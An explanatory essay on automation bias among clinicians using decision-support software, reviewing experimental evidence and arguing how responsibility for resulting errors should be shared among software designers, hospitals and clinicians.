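# Shared responsibility among designers, hospitals and clinicians for preventing automation bias

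## What automation bias is and what it means to be responsible for it

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists first described it in aviation, and later research found it among clinicians who use clinical decision support. This software gives clinicians findings, risks or recommendations about a particular patient, such as an alert about two drugs that interact badly, a mark on a mammogram, or a score for the risk of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection).

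Much of this software helps patients, and a clinician who ignored it would often do worse. But sometimes the software is wrong and the clinician accepts its advice. By then, a company has decided what the software looks for and how it presents the answer, and a hospital has decided to buy it, where to put it, and how long staff have for each case. The clinician acts last and is the most visible. Whether she should carry all or most of the responsibility depends partly on exactly what the bias is and where it comes from.

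### Wrong advice and missing advice

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) uses an older definition, in which people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and this one can fail in two ways.

A commission error is acting on wrong advice from a system. For example, electrocardiographs commonly print a computer's reading of the heart rhythm next to the trace, and the reading is sometimes wrong. *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which a computer wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, a common rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the diagnosis in a quarter of these cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary drugs to treat the supposed disorder and prevent clotting.

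Clinicians make an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cases that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% when they read alone and 39% with the AI. The absence of a mark was apparently enough to make them miss cancers, even though nobody had given them false information about any particular spot.

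Researchers differ on whether this second kind of error counts as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to wrong advice and attribute errors from missing advice to complacency, the drop in attention that comes from watching a reliable machine. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) counts both errors as automation bias and treats complacency as an overlapping phenomenon. The broader definition is safer for questions of responsibility, because a hospital that guards only against wrong advice won't address failures in which the system gives none.

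Lyell and colleagues measured both errors in one experiment. They asked 120 medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each patient's list contained one drug that was plainly dangerous for them. For some patients the system gave no alerts, for some it gave correct ones, and for some it failed to flag the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The students missed the dangerous drug in 49% of scenarios without alerts, 8% with correct alerts and 78% with faulty alerts. They withheld a safe drug in 7% of scenarios without alerts and in 64% of those where a false alert warned against it.

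The students did badly with faulty alerts even though the researchers had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always double-check, and even though each alert linked to the drug reference they needed for checking. Every student went through every condition, so the same students did well with good alerts and badly with faulty ones.

### Justified trust, and the pull of any first opinion

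Relying on a tool is not in itself a bias. In the MASAI trial, which Sánchez reviews, Swedish researchers randomised about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading of their mammograms or to reading with AI support. Radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading, and the reading workload was 44% lower. These results give a radiologist in that programme a good reason to let the system shape her reading.

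Clinicians should be held to a standard of appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Nobody can meet this standard in full, because clinicians aren't told which outputs are wrong, but they can use enough of their own judgement to have a fair chance of telling. Rejecting correct outputs also does harm. In their joint statement *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies warn of "algorithmic aversion", the habit of rejecting what a machine offers. A policy that simply made clinicians more suspicious could therefore do patients as much harm as good.

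Changing one's mind after seeing the AI's output therefore neither proves nor rules out automation bias. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents gave reasons for their revisions. When they changed the rating of a mammogram, some said that the AI had pointed to a finding they had overlooked, and others said that they trusted it more than their own first judgement. When they changed only how confident they felt, trust was the main reason. The entry in the patient's record can be the same whether a resident looked again and saw the lesion, which is new evidence, or felt surer only because the AI agreed, without examining anything further.

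Automation bias also overlaps with anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever information comes first. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant number can drag later estimates towards it. Researchers on advice-taking measure the pull with a ratio called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

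If a pathologist first thinks that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, then reads an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, she has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points between her estimate and the AI's. The weight she gave the advice is therefore 10/20, or 0.5. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it completely.

A colleague's opinion can anchor a clinician as much as a machine's. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled as the work of either an AI system or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Automation bias differs from anchoring in that the machine's output replaces a check the clinician would otherwise have made. Omission errors show the difference best, because a system that flags nothing may offer no figure to anchor on and can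 still stop a clinician from looking. The two overlap somewhat, though, since clinicians can take a blank screen as a first opinion that all is well, and some researchers count anchoring on a machine's advice as one facet of automation bias.

### How the bias arises

The effort needed to check a machine's output varies a great deal. A radiologist can check a mark on an image by looking at the marked spot. A doctor checking a drug alert has to open the reference and read it. To check a diagnosis that a language model proposes, she may have to reason through the whole case, which is the work the model seemed to save. Sánchez suggests that this difference could explain why AI has helped clinicians in bounded detection tasks but did not measurably help in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, though he calls this an untested hypothesis.

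A medical AI system's perceived authority makes it feel legitimate to save effort by relying on its output. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, points out that a system has this authority once it has passed validation and been approved for clinical use. He considers automation bias most dangerous when that authority is combined with time pressure and a demanding task, and finds all three in the work of pathologists who examine bone marrow. Deferring to an approved product is not foolish, but approval concerns how a system performs over many patients and does not establish that its output is correct for a particular one.

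People pay less attention to checking an automated system when it is usually right. If a sepsis alert has worked well for months, a ward doctor gains nothing on most nights from also checking the charts, and other patients need her time. She checks the charts less often, without any warning when the alert fails. Parasuraman and Manzey found that this kind of complacency appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and that simple practice does not cure it. They concluded that automation bias involves similar attention processes, that it affects both novices and experts, and that training and instructions do not prevent it.

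It is unsettled how much each of these causes contributes. Lyell and colleagues note that people who make commission errors have often failed to consult the information that would have exposed the wrong advice, which fits the explanation that they were saving effort. But some people in human-factors experiments consulted everything they needed and made the error anyway, a pattern known as "looking but not seeing". This matters for blame because a clinician who never opened the chart skipped a step she could have taken. It is much harder to say what she should have done differently if she read the chart and still didn't see that the advice was wrong.

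### Two measurements of its size

The best-known figures come from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and graded each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a grade presented as an AI system's suggestion, though the researchers had written it themselves. The first ten suggestions were correct, which let the radiologists build up trust, and twelve of the next forty were deliberately wrong.

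| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These are very large drops, but the radiologists saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the comparison is between wrong advice and right advice rather than no advice. Part of the gap may therefore come from correct suggestions improving their readings.

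Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a far smaller number with a different method. Their 28 participants, nearly all of them practising pathologists and most with over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. This estimate matters in practice because a genetic test on a sample with too few tumour cells can come back falsely negative. Participants first worked alone, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate on the screen. The researchers used a real detection model and planted no errors. The model was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the others, largely because these came from laboratories and tissues unlike its training data.

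An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level that direct DNA sequencing requires. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, the participant had switched to the AI's side of that threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in the other 38. Those 38 cases, out of 560, give the study's automation bias rate of about 7%.

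Rosbach and colleagues also report that the AI brought participants' estimates closer to the truth by a few percentage points on average. But when participants followed the AI and moved an estimate across the clinically important threshold, the change was more often harmful than helpful. A hospital that looked only at average error would miss this harm.

The 7% figure could understate or overstate automation bias. Its denominator includes all the estimates where the AI was right or the pathologist was already wrong, and the AI could not have spoiled a correct judgement in those cases. The rate would be higher if it were calculated only from cases where the AI was wrong and the pathologist had been right. However, people who estimate the same difficult image twice, two weeks apart, will sometimes land on different sides of a threshold without AI. The experiment had no second unaided round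 to show how often that happens, so some of the 38 cases may reflect ordinary variation.

Studies define automation bias differently. Rosbach and colleagues count a wrong answer as automation bias only if the same person had earlier got the case right. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with breast-imaging residents, counted any answer that matched the AI's wrong suggestion, whether or not the resident would have made the same mistake alone. Readers comparing percentages from different studies therefore need to check which definition each one used.

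The pathologists anchored on the AI's estimate, giving it about as much weight as their own. Their average weight of advice was 0.51, in a version of the ratio that runs from 0 to 1. As Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, averaging the two estimates is roughly what a rational person should do when advice is honest and independent. But it is worrying that the AI's estimate still influenced participants, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own.

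### What researchers dispute about experience and time pressure

Most studies find that experience reduces automation bias, but it is unclear whether it does so enough to rely on. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists still got more than half of the wrongly labelled cases wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reported more encouraging results. Nine readers examined brain scans on which an AI had sometimes marked an aneurysm that was not there. Inexperienced readers called 63% of the falsely marked scans unremarkable when reading alone, but only 23% when they could see the marks. Very experienced readers called 63% unremarkable in both conditions. Each group contributed 30 readings, so the result for the experts may reflect just a few unusually steady people.

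In the pathology study, each step up a four-step scale of experience was associated with a decrease of 0.06 in the weight given to the AI, on a scale from 0 to 1. This effect is modest, so a hospital cannot safely assume that its consultants are immune to automation bias. Rosbach and colleagues add that senior staff's greater caution towards the AI may also lead them to discard good advice.

Findings on time pressure conflict more openly. In theory, hurried people should rely more on the machine, and some experiments confirm this while others find the reverse. Rosbach and colleagues showed half of their images with a ten-second countdown. The average weight of advice was 0.54 with the countdown and 0.48 without it, a statistically significant difference, but the number of overturned correct judgements was 19 in both conditions. The overturned estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage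 points with the countdown and 19 without it, which the researchers read as a sign that time pressure makes the bias more severe. With only 19 cases in each condition and a wide spread in both, that difference could easily be chance.

Lyell and colleagues found that neither interruptions nor more complicated cases changed the rate of automation errors among their students. Workload may still affect these errors in a hospital, because a countdown on a web page or a single interruption is a poor substitute for the ninth hour of a shift with a queue of specimens waiting.

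### From the laboratory to the ward

The same caution applies to the experiments as a whole. Dratsch and colleagues had the system give wrong answers in 12 of 40 cases, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. Their readers also knew that no patient would be harmed by a mistake. The mix of cases alters behaviour too, because people who expect to find disease read images differently. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, radiologists read a test set with a much higher proportion of cancers than ordinary screening. They caught markedly more of the cancers, and raised markedly more false alarms, than the radiologists who had originally screened the same women in routine practice.

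Laboratory experiments may exaggerate automation bias, but they may also understate it. If the bias grows because a system is nearly always right, then an experiment with a 30% error rate gives readers repeated chances to become suspicious, while a real system that fails once in several hundred cases gives them hardly any. The experiments show that clinicians are susceptible to the bias, but not how many patients a given hospital will harm this way in a year.

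Measuring the net effect of a system, including its benefits, requires trials in practice such as MASAI, whose results already include the effects of any automation bias the Swedish radiologists had. The AI-supported arm caught 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% in the other arm, with the same rate of false alarms. This is good evidence for one system in one screening programme, but it would be reckless to assume the same result for a sepsis alert.

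### Who controls what

Three parties influence whether a clinician accepts or questions a system's output. The designer (the company and the people who build the system) chooses the training data, what the system predicts and how it displays the output. Some of these choices affect how much users rely on the system. The hospital, through its administrators, decides whether to buy the system, whether to test it on the hospital's own patients, at what point in the working day clinicians use it, how many cases each clinician must handle and whether anyone tracks errors afterwards. The clinician decides in each case whether to look again, ask a colleague or override the system's output.

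They also differ in what they can see. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert from a large maker of patient-record software, before anyone had evaluated it independently. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Sánchez argues that clinicians could not have discovered those rates, however careful they were, because they see alerts one patient at a time. A hospital could have calculated them from its thousands of records.

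Some errors are made even earlier, in choosing what a program measures. A commercial program that selected patients for extra care used past spending to measure illness. Less money is spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program passed many of them over. In a simulation, replacing spending with a direct measure of illness raised the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. Whoever chose spending as the target made that error, and a doctor reading the resulting list could not have seen it.

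The division of control is not always this clear. A hospital may be able to adjust an alert's threshold, or the vendor may have fixed it. A clinician may have the formal right to override but only four minutes to use it.

### Three meanings of responsibility

Gitau asks who is responsible when such a diagnosis harms someone: the clinician who did not scrutinise the recommendation, the developer whose model was foreseeably overconfident, or the institution that installed it without adequate safeguards. He considers the question unresolved in both philosophy and law. Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several meanings, so people who seem to disagree are often answering different questions.

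Forward-looking responsibility is a duty to ensure that something does or does not happen. A night nurse has this responsibility for the patients on her ward before anything has gone wrong. Backward-looking responsibility means being answerable, and perhaps deserving blame, for something that has already happened. Liability is a legal obligation to compensate, and it can fall on someone who did nothing morally wrong.

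An invented case shows how much these can differ. A hospital runs a sepsis alert. One spring its laboratory renames a blood test, and the alert stops receiving the result, with no error message. The hospital's head of informatics is supposed to compare the alerts with confirmed sepsis cases every month. He has the staff and time to do this but has not done it since the winter. On a night shift in June, a doctor with thirty patients passes over a man whose pulse and temperature are slowly rising, because no alert has fired and the hospital's protocol requires her to see flagged patients first, and the man loses a leg.

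The head of informatics is mainly to blame. He had a clear duty to run the check, he could easily have done so, and it would probably have exposed the fault. The doctor is answerable in a more limited sense. She owes the patient an honest account of that night, but this does not mean that she did wrong.

The doctor may still face a claim for compensation. Sánchez summarises negligence in malpractice law as a departure from the customary standard of care, and a court could find that a competent doctor reads the chart whether or not an alert has sounded. She or her insurer would then pay for a failure that began elsewhere.

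The company that designed the software has the most pressing duty for the future, because only it can make the software report a missing input in every hospital that uses it. The company has this duty from the day it learns of the fault, even if nobody there could have foreseen that a laboratory would rename a test. The hospital must also restart its monthly check, whoever now holds the post.

If the head of informatics had twice asked for an analyst to run the comparison, and the hospital's board had refused both times to save a salary, most of the blame would shift to the board. The doctor's legal position might not change, and the company would still have the same software to repair.

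## Grounds for dividing responsibility among the three parties

Responsibility in the sepsis case depended on who could have found the fault, who should have known that the monthly checks had stopped, and whose job it was to run them. Such facts are grounds for holding someone responsible. Much of the disagreement about clinical AI is over which grounds should count most, because they do not all apply to the same party.

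### Five grounds and where they point

Philosophers usually treat control and knowledge as the minimum conditions for moral responsibility. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, hold that a person is morally responsible for what she does only if she has enough influence over it and knows enough about it. Lacking either excuses her only if the lack is not her fault. Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision-making*, similarly hold that someone is responsible for a consequence if she was free to act otherwise and a reasonable person could have foreseen it. A company that never considered how tired doctors would use its product is not excused by that ignorance, because it should have considered it.

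Another ground is the ability to prevent harm at reasonable cost. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality, under which someone ought to take a precaution when

B < P × L

Here B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose that 200 hospitals run the same sepsis alert. Each hospital has a 1 in 1,000 chance every year that an input silently goes missing and a patient suffers an injury costing £1 million. Writing a warning for missing inputs costs £40,000. A single hospital's expected harm is £1,000 a year, so it would take 40 years to recover the cost. The company that makes the alert can protect all 200 hospitals with one warning, and their combined expected harm is £200,000 a year. The company's advantage over a single hospital is the same whatever price is put on an injury, though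 many people object to setting one at all.

A professional role brings duties that do not depend on how much control a person has in a given case. Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, derive four such duties from the ideal that doctors and patients decide together. A doctor must understand the patient's condition and options, have reason to trust her evidence, understand the benefits and harms, and explain them clearly enough for the patient to weigh them. Hospitals also owe patients care, and the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US physicians, lists executive accountability first among its foundations for adopting AI. Software developers have no comparable profession, and Smith and colleagues point out that no regulator can remove them from a register, as it can a doctor.

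Benefiting from the system is the weakest ground for blame. The company earns money from it, the hospital may need fewer staff hours, and the clinician may finish sooner. None of this is wrong in itself, but it seems fair that those who gain from a risky activity should help pay for the injuries it causes. This is one argument for the insurance pools that Smith and colleagues suggest.

| Ground | Designer | Hospital | Clinician |
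|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Chooses what the system predicts and how it shows the result | Chooses whether, where and at what pace staff use it | Accepts or overrides each output in the time available |
| Knowledge or foreseeability | Knows the training data and can collect fault reports from every customer | Can compare outputs with outcomes in its own records | Knows the patient, but sees the system's errors one at a time |
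| Prevention at reasonable cost | Low cost per patient, because one repair reaches every hospital | Moderate cost, for testing, monitoring and staffing | Low cost for a glaring error, high if every case needs a full check |
| Professional role | No professional regulator, and a disputed duty to patients | A duty of care to all its patients | A long-established duty to the individual patient |
| Benefit | Revenue | Lower workload or better results | Less effort, and sometimes better decisions |

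The grounds support different kinds of responsibility. Blame for a past error requires control and knowledge. The ability to prevent harm matters most for deciding who should act next, professional role for deciding who must answer to the patient, and benefit for deciding who should pay. Adding up the rows to get one score for each party would therefore be a mistake.

### The case for the clinician alone

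The traditional view is that the clinician bears the responsibility, and there are good arguments for it. She makes the last decision, so she can stop an error that everyone before her missed. She can also examine the patient and notice that he looks worse than his score suggests, whereas the company and the hospital set conditions for thousands of patients they never meet. Smith and colleagues reject this view but present the argument for it fairly. Many people and machines may inform a decision, but somebody has to weigh what they offer, and detecting bad advice is part of that job.

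The clinician also has a duty to the patient that neither the designer nor the hospital has, because the patient agreed to treatment out of trust in her and has probably never heard of the software company. *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, the AMA's framework of August 2026, describes physicians as having adapted to new tools throughout history while preserving the core responsibilities of their profession. If clinicians could blame the supplier whenever a tool misled them, patients would have less reason to trust them with it.

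Making one party responsible also gives patients one clear place to complain. Someone who has lost a leg should not have to find out which of three organisations misconfigured a blood test. And a clinician who knows that nobody else will answer for a mistake has a strong reason to double-check.

These arguments fit what Gundersen and Bærøe call the ordinary evidence model, which treats an AI output as one more piece of medical evidence, like a laboratory result. On this view, once trials have shown that the system is accurate and regulators have approved it, responsible use depends on the doctor's expertise and judgement. She does not need to know how the software works, just as she does not need to know how a scanner works. The philosopher Alex London similarly points out that doctors already rely on drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, and on overall impressions of a patient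 that they could not fully explain.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 empirical studies, 27 of which discussed accountability. Thirteen papers held that the clinician remains responsible, and two pointed out that vendors, developers and workflow designers increasingly influence clinical decisions. These counts indicate how common each view is among researchers, but the studies rarely tested accountability in practice.

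### Responsibility without control

A clinician who makes the final decision has little control over an AI error if she has no realistic chance of catching it. Smith and colleagues compare AI advice with advice from a colleague, who has access to the same information and whom she can ask for reasons. She cannot question an opaque system like this, and the hospital uses it because it can find things that she cannot. The company warns her that the output may be wrong and tells her to check it. She is at fault if she follows a wrong output or rejects a correct one, but she cannot tell which outputs are wrong. Smith and colleagues conclude that a clinician who had to carry all the responsibility would be justified in refusing to use AI, and patients would then lose its benefits.

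This dilemma is less severe than it sounds. Doctors often act on evidence they cannot verify, such as a blood test with a known rate of false positives, and nobody should blame them for every false positive. They are at fault if they handle the evidence badly, whatever the outcome. By the same standard, a clinician who used an AI output sensibly would not be at fault if she turned out to be wrong. But this standard also undermines the case for holding her solely responsible, since a patient may still have suffered harm that somebody else could have prevented.

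The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human operator of a partly automated system takes the blame for a failure, even when that person had little control over what went wrong. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) make a similar point about legal liability in *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*. In their example, a system recommends starting insulin for a patient with diabetes, and the doctor can accept the recommendation or make her own decision. She may not know that the system is less accurate for patients of some ethnic backgrounds, and its advice may already have made her doubt her own view. They compare her with a driver whose Tesla is steering itself.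 They report that in many collisions the car's Autopilot stopped steering less than a second before impact, too late for the driver to take over safely. In countries with fault-based law, the driver would probably still be liable.

Lawton, who heads clinical AI at a hospital trust, lists himself as "a potential liability sink" among the paper's competing interests. Clinicians have an interest in this argument, but that does not make it wrong. A mismatch between responsibility and control can be corrected by spreading the responsibility more widely or by giving the clinician more control, and Lawton and colleagues favour both. The diabetes system could give clinicians more control by predicting how each treatment would affect the patient's blood tests and risk of a heart attack, then leaving the choice to doctor and patient. They think clinicians would accept liability more readily for decisions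 they understood and controlled.

Patients can still take their complaints to one place if responsibility is shared. Even when it does not deserve the blame, the hospital could receive every complaint, explain what happened and arrange compensation, then settle with the company and its own staff.

### Sharing responsibility with the software company

Smith and colleagues go further and argue that the company itself has a duty of care to patients. By selling a system meant to influence clinical decisions, it has chosen to affect patients. It meets both of their conditions for responsibility because it can foresee that the system will sometimes produce a harmful output that a clinician accepts, and because nobody forces it to sell the product.

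The clinician often has less freedom than the company. In one example from Smith and colleagues, Britain's NICE, which advises the health service on treatments, endorses an AI system, and the hospital buys it and expects staff to use it. The clinician's insurer expects the same, and the patient has asked for it. She could still refuse, but only by resisting pressure that the company did not face when it chose to enter the market. Smith and colleagues concentrate on the company and the clinician, but their example also shows how much of the pressure comes from the hospital.

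Smith and colleagues accept that a company removes some of its responsibility by warning users to check every output, but not all of it, because the company can foresee that busy clinicians will check imperfectly. They still hold clinicians responsible for reckless decisions and for following a glaringly dangerous recommendation. They give the example of a real model, never used on patients, that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia. In its training data, patients with asthma died less often because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care, so the model treated asthma as a sign of low risk. If a hospital used the model to decide whom to send home, a doctor ought to notice the error, but on a crowded winter ward she might not. Smith and colleagues would hold both her and the company responsible.

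The pneumonia example is important because the doctor could have caught the error without understanding the model. Most of their case rests on opacity, and they concede that it would have "less bite" if systems could explain themselves well. But automation bias also affects people who can check a system's output, such as the students in the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues. A company that makes its system perfectly transparent can still foresee that people will stop checking, so it still bears some responsibility.

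Foreseeability alone could spread responsibility too widely. A company that makes kitchen knives can foresee that some customers will cut themselves, but few people would blame it for each cut. Responsibility should also depend on whether the company could have reduced the harm at reasonable cost without making the product useless. A knife has to be sharp to be useful, but designers can make a sepsis alert notify users when it stops receiving a blood test.

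### Whether anyone can be blamed for a bias that works unnoticed

Someone might accept everything so far and still deny that automation bias is ever anybody's fault. The argument can run as follows:

1. A person deserves blame for an error only if she could have known that she was making it and could have avoided it.
2. Automation bias works unnoticed, so a clinician under its influence does not know that it is distorting her judgement.
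3. Effort does not remove the bias.
4. The clinician therefore does not deserve blame for errors that the bias causes.
5. The people at the company and the hospital did not make the error, and nobody deserves blame for an error that someone else made.
6. Therefore nobody deserves blame.

The second premise holds only in some cases. It applies to clinicians who look at information without taking it in, but a clinician who never opened the drug reference at least knows that she has not.

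The third premise has some support, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. But people may still be able to avoid particular errors even if nobody can eliminate the tendency that causes them. For example, a surgeon who knows that people forget things, however hard they try not to, can count the swabs before closing the wound.

The strongest reply is that blame can rest on an earlier choice, an idea philosophers call tracing. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we blame him because he chose, while sober, to drink and drive. Holly Smith, a philosopher whose work Lang and colleagues use, calls an earlier act a "benighting act" if someone culpably damages her own later knowledge by it. A clinician who skips a required check may then sincerely believe that the patient is safe, but her belief does not excuse her if she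 had time for the check and knew why it mattered.

Tracing also defeats the fifth premise. A manager who halves the time allowed for each scan is not influenced by the AI's marks when he makes that choice, and neither is a designer who makes accepting a recommendation take one click and rejecting it take six. Neither makes the later error, but both can know from published experiments that such conditions may make errors more likely. The bias is hard to notice in oneself but much easier to see in the records of a thousand cases, so the people who hold those records have less excuse.

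But tracing does not always identify someone to blame. The philosopher Manuel Vargas has objected that some faults develop without any earlier moment at which the person could reasonably have foreseen the result. Complacency can develop this way. Suppose a night doctor rightly leaves one chart unread because another patient is bleeding. After fifty such nights, she has a habit she never chose. Unless someone warned her or the hospital had set a rule, it is hard to identify a night on which she did wrong.

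Tracing an error to the decision to use AI supports blame only when a better option was available at the time and the person had reason to know it. Lang and colleagues come close to tracing every error to that decision when they argue that hospitals and clinicians who adopt an opaque system choose a kind of blindness. They add that those who refuse the system remain blind in another way, because they keep the errors of unaided human judgement. If both options leave a person ignorant of something important, choosing the better one is hardly a fault.

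### Many hands and responsibility gaps

Tracing an outcome back to earlier choices sometimes reveals so many contributors that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, when writing about public officials. Gundersen and Bærøe raise this problem for a misdiagnosis based on false AI evidence, where blame could fall on the doctor, the institution that adopted the system, the computer scientists who designed it, or even the algorithm.

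Suppose a company sets a high threshold for an alert to spare nurses from false alarms. A hospital buys the alert because it performed well elsewhere, and a ward manager tells staff to see flagged patients first. Each decision may be defensible, but together they can leave an unflagged sick patient waiting until morning. It is therefore more useful to ask who had a duty to examine the decisions' combined effect than to look for one bad decision. The hospital is usually best placed to do this because it brings the parts together.

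Andreas Matthias described a different difficulty in 2004, which he called the responsibility gap. As Lang and colleagues reconstruct his argument, systems that continue to learn while in use can become very hard for humans to control or predict. People can be responsible for what a system does only if they can sufficiently control and predict it, so no human is responsible for some of these systems' actions. The problem of many hands arises instead from having too many contributors. Matthias's argument applies less directly to a system that the company freezes before release, although such a system can still be opaque and make errors that nobody predicted.

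Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates responsibility gaps, while Peter Königs asks when they would arise and why they should worry us. Another objection is that if a system diagnoses cancer correctly 97.5% of the time and this meets the standard of care, the remaining errors are misfortunes for which nobody needs to take the blame. Lang and colleagues answer that this assumes the standard is good enough, which is part of the dispute.

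Ezio Di Nucci argues that whoever delegates a task to a machine keeps the responsibility for it. A hospital that uses a program to run a lottery for scarce treatment is as responsible for the result as if it had thrown darts at a board. This argument works well for a lottery, where the hospital has already decided how to allocate the treatment and the program only carries out the decision. Lang and colleagues point out that a diagnosis is different, because the doctor is still working out what to believe and the machine's output is part of her evidence.

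In one example, a radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system that has a better record than he does classifies it as benign with high confidence. He has disagreed with the system before and been wrong, so he follows it and does not recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant and the patient dies. It is hard to see what the radiologist did wrong, because he considered the system's record and his own rather than simply ceasing to think, as in a typical case of automation bias.

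For cases like this, Lang and colleagues propose that the parties voluntarily take responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault. The hospital and its clinicians would explain the AI's recommendations to patients and answer for past harm. The company would anticipate where errors are likely and work to stop them from happening again. The radiologist might tell the family that he relied on a technology that rarely makes mistakes, that this caused grave harm, and that he is sorry. The hospital might help with the family's costs even if it does not regard the error as malpractice.

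The proposal gives the family an answer when no one is to blame, and it doesn't shift blame away from anyone who is. Its weakness is that it depends on goodwill. Lang and colleagues hold that refusing to take on this responsibility is wrong but not blameworthy, which many readers will find puzzling, and a company under commercial pressure could still refuse. Hospitals therefore need to put the most important of these tasks into binding agreements before anyone is hurt.

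People may also be too quick to find gaps in responsibility. If a hospital has never compared its system's outputs with patients' outcomes, an error may look unpredictable only because nobody tried to predict it. In that case, someone who was responsible for checking failed to do so.

### Whether a hospital itself can be blamed

Smith and colleagues treat the software company as something more than its staff, with values and goals of its own. The same reasoning could apply to a hospital, although people who blame a hospital may mean only that some of its administrators were to blame. Smith and colleagues also argue on practical grounds that it may be impossible to establish which technologist's work led to a harmful recommendation, and that no individual employee is likely to be able to compensate the patient fully.

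The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit offer a deeper reason, based on how groups reach decisions. For example, a board of three might agree to buy a system only if it is accurate on the hospital's own patients and staff have time to check it, then vote on each condition separately.

| Board member | Is it accurate here? | Can staff check it? | Personal view on buying |
|---|---|---|---|
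| Ahmed | Yes | Yes | Buy |
| Brown | Yes | No | Do not buy |
| Costa | No | Yes | Do not buy |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Do not buy |

Each question passes by two votes to one, so the hospital buys the system under its own rule, although two of the three members think it should not. No member's view explains the purchase. The decision belongs to the hospital, which can also collect evidence, consider reasons and change course. List and Pettit argue that an organisation with these abilities can be responsible in its own right.

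Sceptics answer that people wrote the voting rule and could have changed it, so the responsibility is ultimately theirs. They add that a hospital feels no guilt, and that fining a public hospital may take money from its patients. These are good reasons to be careful about punishment, but weaker reasons against holding the hospital answerable, because it can admit a failure, compensate the family and change its procedures long after the administrators involved have left. Lang and colleagues mention a New York hospital that in 2012 wrongly discharged a 12-year-old boy, who died of sepsis shortly afterwards. The hospital introduced a new discharge policy with additional checklists, which Lang and colleagues regard as something it owed to the boy and his family as well as to future patients.

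Blaming the hospital should not excuse its administrators. If the board in the sepsis case refused an analyst twice, its members are responsible for that refusal. If each of them acted reasonably and the hospital's procedures still produced a bad decision, the hospital bears some responsibility even though no member does.

### Whether shared responsibility is felt by nobody

A common objection to shared responsibility is that it leaves nobody feeling responsible. In a 1968 experiment that supports this worry, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Among students who believed nobody else could hear, 85% sought help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could hear.

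The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose one careful person catches 90% of a system's errors, so 10% reach patients. Now suppose the company, the hospital and the clinician each check, but each relies on the other two and catches only half. Even if their misses are independent, 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%, of the errors reach patients, which is more than with one careful person checking.

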